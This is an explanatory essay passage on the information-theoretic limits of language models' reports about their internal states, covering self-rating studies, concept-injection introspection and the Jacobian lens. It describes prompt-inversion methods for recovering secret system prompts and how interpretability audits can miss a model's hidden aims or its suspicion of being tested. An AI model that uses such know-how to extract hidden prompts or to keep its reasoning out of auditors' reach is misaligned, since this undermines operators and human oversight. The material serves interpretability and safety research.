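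In the step from state to word, only LayerNorm's subtraction of the average is a projection in the mathematical sense, a linear map that has no further effect if applied again. Rescaling isn't linear, the unembedding matrix increases the number of dimensions, and greedy decoding produces the same word for every state in a region. Liu and colleagues call the whole step a "projection", as informal discussions often do. The term suggests a shadow, which flattens an object but keeps the same shape while the object and the light stay still.

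When a model samples its words, the same internal state can produce different words on different draws. Information theory calls this a noisy channel, a process whose input sets only the probabilities of its outputs.

### One report or many

With sampling, the toy state (3, 1) usually produces "A", but it produces "B" about 12% of the time and "C" about once in 1,250 draws. The state (5, 2) produces "B" about 5% of the time and "C" about once in 170,000 draws. Because each state can produce all three tokens, a single token can't prove which state the model was in. Observing "B" only multiplies the odds of (3, 1) over (5, 2) by about 2.5.

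Repeated draws are much more informative. On average, 100 draws would produce about 12 Bs from (3, 1) and 5 from (5, 2). With enough draws, the frequencies approach the true probabilities, which determine the state exactly. But the number of draws needed can be impractical. Estimating how rare "C" is in the second state would take hundreds of thousands.

The same distinction appears in research on recovering hidden prompts. Morris and Zhao (2023) found in *Language Model Inversion* that next-token probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. When they could see only the model's text, they could still reconstruct the prompt by estimating enough of the probabilities from samples. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) improved on this by using the full probabilities from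 several successive steps.

Whether someone can collect many samples depends on the situation. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) contrasts an attacker who intercepts one response to somebody else's prompt with a user who can query a chatbot that has a secret system prompt as often as they like. Even when repeated queries are possible, resubmitting the same text may not reproduce exactly the same state. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's service returned slightly different probabilities for identical queries, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware.

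In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues describe a case where a change to a model's internal state altered the probabilities of its answers but not its most likely answer. They added a vector representing a concept, such as "death" or "bread", to the middle layers of an open model with 32 billion parameters while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. With a plain version of the question, the most likely answer was "no" with or without an injection. The average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Detecting this difference reliably from sampled answers would require tens of thousands of samples.

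The gap became much larger when the researchers included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. The average probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, so a single "yes" would now be strong evidence of an injection. A single "no" would still be weak evidence against it, since the model would give that answer about 60% of the time even after an injection. If the chance of an injection was 50% beforehand, a "no" would only reduce it to about 38%.

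In this experiment, much of the loss happened before the final normalization. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to vectors from earlier layers to see what the model would have answered at each stage. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. These numbers may not reflect a hidden belief that the last layers suppressed, because the model itself never applies the matrix at the earlier layers. But they do suggest that even the full output probabilities can understate a difference that was much clearer a few layers earlier.

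### Asking a model for a number

Researchers often ask models to rate their own states on a numerical scale. Anthropic, for example, has asked its models to rate their own sentiment when assessing their welfare. A one-digit rating leaves out most of what the model could have expressed.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight open models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters to rate their own states during conversations in which another model played the user. At every turn, each model rated from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was "right now". The researchers deleted each question and its answer before the conversation went on, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. The first version of the study, from March 2026, used 40 conversations, and a later version used 100 conversations of ten turns each.

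The researchers built a probe for each of the four states to compare with the ratings. Each probe is a direction in the residual stream. For happiness, they instructed the model to be happy and then to be sad, and based the direction on the difference between its average activations in the two cases. The probe score is how far an activation lies along this direction. When the researchers pushed activations along it, a separate judge model usually rated the responses as sounding happier, so the probes seem to capture something relevant, though it may be only the mood the model expresses.

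They then read each rating in three ways. The greedy reading takes the most likely digit, and the sampled reading takes the digit the model actually wrote when the program drew at random. The expected rating is an average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities:

$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p(i).$$

In one conversation about moving house, a Llama model answered "5" to the question about happiness, and its expected rating was 5.29. If a later turn had raised the expected rating to 5.4, the model might well have written "5" again.

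The greedy ratings were concentrated on very few values, with at most about the variety of an even choice between two digits. The expected ratings had the variety of an even choice among two or three digits, and they followed the probes more closely. The table gives the correlation of each type of rating with the probe score at the moment of answering, where 1 means both always ranked the turns in the same order and 0 means they were unrelated.

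| State | Greedy digit | Sampled digit | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interested | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focused | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsive | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The model's probabilities therefore contain some information that its written answer loses. The expected rating also loses information, since a model certain of 5 gets the same score as one split equally between 4 and 6. For focus and impulsivity, none of these methods recovered much.

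### The question changes what the rating measures

Someone who asks a model how happy it is wants to know about its state during the conversation, before the question. If the answer is about a different state, a better way of reading it won't help. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also compared the ratings with the probe scores from the model's preceding response. Among the cases with a significant positive relationship, these earlier scores explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for the scores at the moment of answering.

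The rating question itself seems to strengthen the relationship between the probe score and the rating. When the researchers took the score at the same point after the user's ordinary next message, the relationship was as weak as before the question. The rating question moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from that ordinary reading, and a neutral question about the length of the last response moved it by just as much. The rating question also narrowed the spread of the scores, in the median case to about a fifth of its normal size. Asking for a rating therefore seems to change the state that the rating is supposed to measure.

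The model's earlier state still exists, because later tokens can't alter the activations at earlier positions. The model could in principle attend to those activations and base its rating on them, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it did.

When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the matching rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings weren't simply invented. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the happiness rating was much more strongly related to the probe for interest than to the one for happiness. The models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of the user.

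All eight models are small by 2026 standards, and the researchers ran them at reduced precision and didn't let them reason before answering. The larger ones did no better at tracking the state before the question, but that is weak evidence about models many times their size. The relationship between the rating and the probe reading at the moment of answering may also be partly circular, because the probe could be picking up the rating the model is about to give. Martorell and Bianchi note that earlier comparisons, including Anthropic's, took their probe readings only after the question. Agreement at that point can't establish that the rating describes the preceding conversation.

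## How much of a state a report could carry

A rating from 0 to 9 can distinguish at most ten states, however good the model is at rating itself. Longer reports can distinguish more, up to a limit that information theory expresses in bits. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a choice among $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits. A one-digit rating therefore carries at most about 3.3 bits.

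### Counting states and counting texts

At 16 bits per number, one activation vector in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral takes up 65,536 bits, and a token from the model's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits. A report therefore needs at least 3,856 tokens to specify an arbitrary activation vector exactly.

A text this efficient would have to use every token in the vocabulary equally often and in any order, so it would be gibberish. Fluent English is partly predictable, so each token carries less information. If the words so far leave the equivalent of eight equally likely options for the next token, that token carries only 3 bits, and the report grows to almost 22,000 tokens. The full state for the web-spinning prompt contains 1.5 million numbers and would take more than 1.4 million tokens to report, even at 17 bits per token.

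By this count, a 100-token report can hold at most 1,700 bits, less than 3% of the bits in one activation. But the count assumes the activation could be any of $2^{65{,}536}$ vectors, and a model produces only a tiny fraction of them.

### Quoting the prompt

Suppose a model has just read a 20-token prompt. There are at most $2^{340}$ such prompts, so 340 bits are enough to identify the resulting state. The model can provide this information by quoting the 20 tokens. Anyone with the weights can then rerun the model on those tokens to recover the activation.

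Quoting the prompt works because the reader already has the weights. At 16 bits per parameter, they take up about 128 billion bits, so sending them with the prompt would take far more space than sending the vector. If researchers have steered the state, the report must also specify the vector they added. This takes only nine more bits if they chose it from a known list of 500 concepts and always added it in the same way.

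But a quoted prompt doesn't explain the state it identifies. "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" identifies a state in which "spider" is active, but an auditor who reads the quotation doesn't learn that the state represents a spider. The auditor would learn this from the sentence "the state represents a spider", even though that sentence is true of an enormous number of different states. The number of bits in a report limits how many states it can distinguish, but it is a poor guide to how much a reader will understand.

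### What a clever reader can't restore

Most reports neither quote the prompt nor list the coordinates, so they leave the reader with some uncertainty. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify a state $X$, and the conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the number still needed by someone who has read the report $Y$. The difference is the information that the report carries about the state, known as mutual information:

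$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

If a reader then forms a guess $Z$ using only the report, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Analyzing a report cannot add information about the state that the report didn't already carry, though a better reader can extract more of what is there. This limit applies only if the report is the reader's sole source of information about the state. A reader who also has the prompt can learn things about the state that the report omits.

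Fano's inequality turns the remaining uncertainty into a rate of error. If there are $m$ possible states and the reader's guess is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$H(X \mid Y) \le h_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(m-1).$$

The term $h_2(P_e)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is never more than one bit. Rearranging gives

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(X \mid Y) - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}.$$

In words, a reader who is still very uncertain after reading the report must often guess wrong.

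Suppose a model has one of 1,024 equally likely hidden aims, and its only report is a single digit. Specifying the aim takes 10 bits and the digit carries at most 3.3, so at least 6.7 bits of uncertainty remain. Fano's inequality implies that a reader who guesses the aim will be wrong at least 57% of the time. The actual error rate is at least 99%, because ten digits can lead to at most ten different guesses. Fano's inequality often understates the error, but it is useful because it requires only the remaining uncertainty and the number of options.

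Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) use both inequalities in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* to argue that a model trained on descriptions can't recover what the descriptions left out, however large it is. All three work with a company, Duo Dimensio, and their paper promotes a rival kind of model trained directly on numerical records. But the mathematics is standard, and their definition of fidelity is helpful. A description is faithful for a set of questions if it determines the answer to each one. For example, "loss development was adverse" answers whether an insurer's losses developed badly, but it doesn't give the figures.

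Likewise, if an auditor only wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, an accurate "yes" or "no" gives them all the relevant information, even though it carries one bit and the activation it reports on has 65,536.

### Recovering the state approximately

A reader may also be satisfied with an approximate copy of the state. Researchers often score such a copy by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

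$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{total variance}}.$$

An exact copy of the activation scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. Rate-distortion theory gives the best score achievable with a given number of bits.

The standard example is a number drawn from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. Stanford University's *Lecture 17* derives that the smallest possible average squared error with $r$ bits per number is $\sigma^2 2^{-2r}$. Each extra bit therefore cuts the error to a quarter, and one bit per number can give an FVE of up to 0.75. A report that uses that bit to say whether each number is above or below average reaches only about 0.64. Getting close to 0.75 requires encoding many numbers together.

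For an activation with $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance and a report of $R$ bits in total, the best possible score is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - 2^{-2R/d}.$$

A 500-token report in fluent English carries 1,500 bits at 3 bits per token. With $d = 4{,}096$, the exponent is −0.73 and the FVE is about 0.40. At the maximum of 17 bits per token, 500 tokens carry 8,500 bits, so the exponent is −4.15 and the FVE is about 0.94. An ideal code could therefore recover most of the variance with about an eighth of the bits needed for an exact copy.

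In real activations, a few directions typically account for much of the variance, so a report can do better by using its bits on those directions. A lecture from Linköping University gives the best way to divide the bits, known as reverse water-filling. One picks an error level $\lambda$ and describes each direction whose variance exceeds $\lambda$ just precisely enough to reduce its error to $\lambda$. The other directions get no bits.

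Suppose 100 directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 3,996 share the remaining 10% equally. Each of the 100 then has about 360 times the variance of each of the others. It takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 360$, or about 4.25 bits, to bring the error in one of them down to the level of the rest. Doing this for all 100 takes about 425 bits and brings the FVE to 0.90. Spreading the remaining 1,075 of 1,500 bits over all 4,096 directions raises it only to 0.93. The same 1,500 bits gave an FVE of 0.40 when all directions had equal variance.

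For a given total variance, independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance are the hardest case to describe, so a real report can exceed the formula's value. The quoted prompt, for example, gets an FVE of 1 with 340 bits. A trained verbalizer's short descriptions could therefore score well above 0.40 without contradicting information theory.

A reconstruction can also score well while missing something important. At 425 bits, the report in the example leaves out 3,996 of the 4,096 directions. If a model's suspicion that it was being tested lay along one of those directions, the reconstruction could explain 90% of the variance and contain no trace of the suspicion.

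### What the reader already has

The quoted prompt shows how much depends on the reader's other sources of information. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, analyse the same dependence in human conversation. A speaker intends a meaning $M$ in a context $C$ and produces an utterance $U$. They ask how well a listener can recover the meaning from the utterance alone. The listener's uncertainty splits into two parts:

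$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that would remain even if the listener knew the context. The second is what the context would clear up. By Fano's inequality, the probability of recovering the right meaning from a finite set $\mathcal{M}$ is at most

$$1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - h_2}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)},$$

where $h_2$ again stands for at most one bit. This holds for any listener who has only the utterance, including a language model with unlimited training data, because the model's activations are themselves computed from the utterance.

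Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on Mandarin, which lets speakers drop a pronoun when the context makes it obvious. They used about 905,000 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which had no pronoun. They trained small networks to predict the intended pronoun from the activations of six models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. Under the theorem, the highest possible accuracy was about 93%. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" was 85% accurate, and the networks did little better.

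This is a mild test. A correctly calculated ceiling can't be exceeded, so the experiment mainly checks whether the ceiling was estimated correctly. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible forms of utterance, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for a missing pronoun. If they based the ceiling on those forms alone, it ignores clues in the rest of the sentence, and the real ceiling could be higher.

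They extend the bound to continuous meanings, such as colours, by placing as many reference points as possible in the space of meanings, at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. They then argue that a listener who always guesses within $\varepsilon$ of the intended colour must also find the right reference point. This is true if the intended colour is itself a reference point. But if the colour is almost midway between two points, even a very close guess can be nearer to the wrong one, so the step as stated seems to have a gap.

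In Cheng and Cotterell's colour experiment, a speaker saw three colour chips and described one of them to a listener who saw the same three. They kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. For guesses from the words alone, they calculated a ceiling of 70% within a tolerance of 0.2, and no model exceeded it. Even if the exact ceiling is uncertain, it makes sense that guessing a colour from words alone is harder than choosing among three chips, because "darkish red" is enough to pick out one of the three but covers many shades.

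How much a report reveals about an internal state depends on what its reader already has, including the weights, the prompt and any agreed vocabulary. If the report quotes the prompt, a reader with the weights can determine the activation exactly, while a reader without them learns almost nothing about its numerical values.

### Rich experience and a thin report

People often feel that words can't fully convey an experience. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) explain this feeling as a loss of information. They define the richness of an experience as its entropy, $H(X)$, and its ineffability as the uncertainty about the experience that remains after the report, $H(X \mid Y)$. On this definition, ineffability is a matter of degree and requires nothing beyond ordinary physics. They also point out that a rich experience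 isn't necessarily ineffable, since a long enough report might convey it.

They trace much of the loss to attractors, which are stable patterns that brain activity tends to settle into. Many different starting points lead to the same attractor, just as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. In their model, sensory input sets off changing activity in working memory, which settles into an attractor, and the person's verbal report depends only on that attractor. Two experiences that took different paths to the same attractor would therefore produce the same report, apart from random variation. The data-processing inequality implies that the report can't recover information lost as the activity settled.

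*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) estimates that the optic nerve carries tens of megabits of information per second, while conscious report can convey at most a few hundred bits per second. It suggests that the feeling of ineffability comes from the information left unreported.

But sorting states into a few categories can keep most of the information that matters for a given purpose. Ji and colleagues cite recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, where each small group of neurons had only one to three distinct response patterns, with abrupt switches between them. Knowing only which patterns had occurred was enough to identify the sound 86.2% of the time, compared with 87.3% using the full recordings.

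The comparison between a brain and a language model has limits. A person usually can't return to an earlier brain state to describe it again, but anyone with the model's weights and the text can recompute its earlier activations.

Ji and colleagues also notice a weakness in conditional entropy as a measure of communication. Suppose Bob thinks of Beethoven whenever Alice thinks of tennis, and at no other time. Bob's thought then identifies Alice's, so the conditional entropy is zero, although Bob has the wrong subject in mind. Ji and colleagues prefer Kolmogorov complexity for communication between people. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, so it counts the extra instructions needed to get from Beethoven to tennis.

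Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't distinguish a report that identifies a state from one that explains it. Given the weights, a short program can compute the activation from a quoted prompt, so by this measure quoting the prompt is an almost perfect report.

### Is the loss irreducible?

Some writers argue that no verbal account of a language model could be complete, because the model's states are continuous and language is discrete. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, compares such an account to copying an oil painting in mosaic. Smaller tiles make the copy closer but never exact. Similarly, no geometric term exactly fits the shape of a watermelon, although anyone can see that it is more like a cantaloupe than a banana.

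If activations were made of ideal real numbers, no language could give each one its own description, because there are more points on a line than there are finite texts. But a computer stores each coordinate of an activation in a fixed number of bits, so a long enough text can record the activation exactly. Converting an activation into a single token does lose information, as Cheng says, but this is because one token is too short to hold it all.

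Cheng's stronger argument is about skill. In an ancient Chinese story, the cook Ding cuts up an ox with perfect ease but can't put the skill into rules. The best angle of the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the earlier angle. Cheng concludes that this mutual dependence makes such knowledge impossible to write down, even in principle.

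Mutual dependence isn't an obstacle in itself. The equations $x = 1 - y/2$ and $y = 1 - x/2$ make each quantity depend continuously on the other, but they fit on one line and have an exact solution, $x = y = 2/3$. Cheng also concedes that a sufficiently thick manual could in theory describe any phenomenon, which fits better with the view that the obstacle is length and limited human patience.

Cheng's formal argument is that no set of readable rules could fully describe a language model, because those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists, and expert systems were much weaker than language models. But the failure of the rules people wrote in the 1980s doesn't show that every possible set of rules would fail. A model's weights and the instructions for using them are a finite set of rules, which someone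 could print and follow by hand. Nobody could understand the model by reading them, so Cheng may still be right that no complete description is short and clear enough for a person to grasp. Whether that's true depends on what people can understand as well as on what language can express, and the limits of information theory don't settle it.

*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) argues more cautiously that a model's written output, and the linguistic features researchers extract from its internals, can be an unreliable guide to its computation. This could be true even if no information were lost, as with a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high.

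### A sentence code that can be reversed

Vandeventer and colleagues illustrate the loss with experiments in which some people described wines and others tried to match the descriptions to the samples. The matches were often little better than chance, even among experienced tasters. The researchers attribute this to the act of description and conclude that no expertise in the reader could have made up for it. The result could also mean that the tasters had no agreed vocabulary, since a word like "flinty" helps only if both people use it for the same taste.

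In Rossi and Rodolà's *Communicating Sound Through Natural Language* (2026), one language model describes a short sound in an English sentence, and another recreates the sound using only that sentence and a shared word list. The sender measures 47 features of the sound, such as its loudness and how quickly it fades. For each feature, the word list divides the range of values into intervals and names each one. The five intervals for loudness are "whisper", "hushed", "mid-power", "forceful" and "thunderous".

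The sender then works all 47 labels into a sentence. A simplified version with three labels might read "A thunderous sound with a swift onset and a short decay." If $\ell$ is the list of labels, $V$ the step that writes the sentence and $U$ the step that reads the labels back, the system requires

$$U(V(\ell)) = \ell$$

for every possible list. This makes $V$ injective, since $U$ can't turn one sentence into two different lists.

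The sentence still loses information about the sound, but the loss happens before the sender writes anything. "Mid-power" covers loudness values from 0.10 up to 0.30, and the receiver uses the midpoint, 0.20, so it can be wrong by up to 0.10. The sentence also omits anything the 47 features don't measure. If every feature had five labels, as loudness does, the labels could carry at most $47 \times \log_2 5$, or about 109 bits. More features or narrower intervals would raise this limit, but they would require a longer sentence or a larger vocabulary.

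The code is also more fragile than ordinary description, because the sender must not replace a label with a synonym. It may only add grammatical words. If it wrote "loud" instead of "thunderous", a human reader would still get the general idea, but the receiver couldn't tell whether the label was "forceful" or "thunderous".

Rossi and Rodolà's sentences inform a human reader as well as the receiver, because the labels are also ordinary descriptions of sound. The same method could turn a rounded activation into a sentence that lists the values of its 4,096 coordinates. The sentence would be true, and a reader could use it to rebuild the rounded vector exactly, but would not learn that the vector had anything to do with spiders.

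## Which internal content can be put into words

A model may be unable to put a fact into words even when its report is long enough to include it. A model that continues a text with lines of equal width has to keep track of how many characters it has written, but it may have no more access to that count than people have to the signals that keep them balanced. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) calls information verbalizable if a model doesn't output it but could if asked.

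*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for such information. This is the tool that found "spider" in the web-spinning prompt.

### How the Jacobian lens works

If one number in a middle layer's activation changes slightly, the change passes through the later layers and slightly shifts the model's final vectors, both at the same token position and at later ones. For small changes, the shift is roughly proportional to the change. The Jacobian matrix is the table of these ratios, with one entry for each pair of a middle-layer number and a final-layer number.

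A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects what the model is doing in that prompt. Strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely after the web-spinning prompt, but in most other texts it would do more to make the model mention spiders. The researchers wanted the general tendency, so they averaged the Jacobian over a thousand prompts. Within each prompt, they averaged over every position $t$ and every position $t'$ at or after it. With $h_\ell(t)$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $f(t')$ for the final vector at position $t'$, the result is

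$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial f(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right).$$

To read an activation $h$ from layer $\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix to get an estimated final vector $\hat{f}$. They then put $\hat{f}$ through the model's usual last steps, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix:

$$\hat{f} = J_\ell h, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(\hat{f})).$$

This gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

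Suppose the earlier toy model, with output vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), has a middle layer, and the layers after it swap the two numbers. Applying the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer state of (1, 3) would score B highest. Applying the Jacobian first gives (3, 1), which correctly favours A.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the direct method, known as the logit lens, in their injection experiment. The logit lens works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two methods on a similar spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

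### The J-space and its capacity

The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer, namely the token's row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. There are many more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions can reproduce practically any activation. The researchers therefore consider only short combinations with no negative weights:

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0.$$

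Here each $v_i$ is the direction of a different token, and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space is the set of all such sums. For an activation outside this set, the J-space component is the nearest point in the set, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

If the last layer of the toy model allowed only one direction at a time, its J-space would be three rays from the origin, one for each token. The nearest point to (3, 1) would be (3, 0), on A's ray, and the remainder would be (0, 1).

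To estimate how many directions are active at once, the researchers kept adding directions to the sum until a new one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this typically happened at about 25 directions. Together, the active directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* warns against treating this percentage as an amount of information.

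Twenty-five active directions can represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which words the lens ranked in its top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were in the top 25 at once across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model had apparently registered the category rather than the individual items.

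Another measurement used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into recurring components called features. Excluding features that mainly trigger the next word, at most about 15% were closely aligned with a few token directions. The least aligned were mostly bookkeeping features, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

The J-space also matters only in some layers. The lens gives meaningful words between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model's layers. After that, it mostly shows the next word of the output. Its word lists for earlier layers are largely noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or the lens fails to read them.

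One experiment that didn't rely on the lens suggests something does change around layer 38. The researchers blended the embeddings of two country names and put the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The activation was a similar blend in early layers, but from about layer 38 it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other.

### Do reports depend on the J-space?

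In the main experiment on verbal reports, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it in one word. When the category was sports, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

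This result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions that make the model say particular words. So the researchers also found a vector for each concept without the lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the activation just before its response, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder.

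When the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the J-space components succeeded 59% of the time and swapping the remainders succeeded 5%. Even those few successes with the remainders seem to have depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space, since the rate fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed. The pattern was similar when they injected a concept and asked the model to name it.

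The lens still determined the split, so the comparison somewhat favours the J-space. A test on 90 prompts with an unspoken middle step, like the web-spinning one, is more convincing because the swapped concept isn't the answer. Swapping J-space components produced the matching answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainders. With the J-space coordinates fixed, the figure for the remainders fell to 6%.

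### Information the model uses but doesn't report

The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The model must therefore hold information about the language in some other form, which it uses for writing but not for answering questions about the language.

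Line width gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters, it broke lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters were in each line, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke lines.

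A model may therefore be able to report a fact in one task but not in another. Asking a model about a state can change that state, as with the ratings that Martorell and Bianchi studied.

### What happens when the J-space is suppressed

To suppress the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten strongest token directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to say next. They varied how many layers this covered. Even in the most severe version, Sonnet 4.5 classified the sentiment of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage almost as well as usual. It could also still predict most ordinary text.

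Suppressing the model's J-space reduced its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step almost to zero. It also did worse at translation, summarizing, analogies and writing sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5, whose J-space was intact. Suppression harmed its performance on school maths problems much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, apparently because writing out the steps reduced its need to hold intermediate results internally.

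Under a milder version of the suppression, the model could still narrate its stream of consciousness fluently, but it used more mechanical and less sensory language. Its language changed in the same way when the researchers asked it to imagine how someone else felt on opening a long-awaited letter. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid descriptions of experience in general, so this result is not evidence that the model describes its own experience accurately.

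### Limits of the lens

The lens has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, so it appears only as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate. A reader who saw "dog", "bites" and "man" in a list couldn't tell who bit whom. Natural language autoencoders can produce full sentences, but they take more compute to train and their sentences can contain made-up details.

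Averaging also hides effects that differ between contexts. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero. The average also describes only small changes, and larger ones may behave differently. In one test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or numbers in prompts that asked for related facts, such as a country's capital. The expected answer came first in 42 of 48 swaps between countries but in none of the 48 between numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may not match those it uses to calculate.

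An activation can also equal several different sums of token directions. In the toy model, (3, 1) equals both 3A + B and 4A + 2B + C. Preferring the shorter sum settles this case, but a real model has many thousands of overlapping directions, and the search for a short sum can select a direction that is similar to the right one but wrong. On an arithmetic problem with the intermediate result 21, for example, the search also selected "26" and "29".

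The lens can therefore miss things an auditor needs to know. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could become so automatic that it bypasses the J-space, as the line breaks did.

### Concepts longer than one token

The same researchers built a "template lens" for longer words, but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance and collect activations for every entry. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes Concept Lens, a method that needs less preparation. One of the paper's prompts describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model first has to identify a black hole, but the Jacobian lens shows only "black", ranked eighth.

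Concept Lens starts from such fragments. It gives the model the original prompt and the fragment "black", and has it complete the phrase in several ways. It then tests each candidate $C$ separately. It tells the model to remember the candidate and follows this with a neutral sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The activations during that sentence still carry traces of the candidate. Subtracting the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each position and taking a weighted average gives a vector for the whole phrase:

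$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t (h_t - \mu_t), \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1.$$

Finally, the method converts this vector to the layer under study and measures how closely its effect on the output matches that of the original activation. This score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose the phrase, so a plausible guess from the prompt shouldn't rank highly unless it also fits the activation.

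Gong and colleagues checked the vectors by splitting 500 words that are normally single tokens into two pieces each, such as "air" and "port". In all five models they tested, the vector for the two pieces was closest to the Jacobian lens's direction for the correct whole word in at least 98% of cases.

Finding an unknown concept was harder. On 2,400 prompts, Concept Lens placed the hidden concept among its top ten results 36.6% of the time when it used the Jacobian lens, and 54.5% when it used a related method called R-lens. The figure for the template lens was 21.7%. The test was fairly generous, because a success at any middle layer counted. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time in every model, so most of the failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates.

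In one example, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two similar puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens produced "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. The model seems to have represented the contradiction internally, although its answer didn't mention it.

### Distinctions that match no human concept

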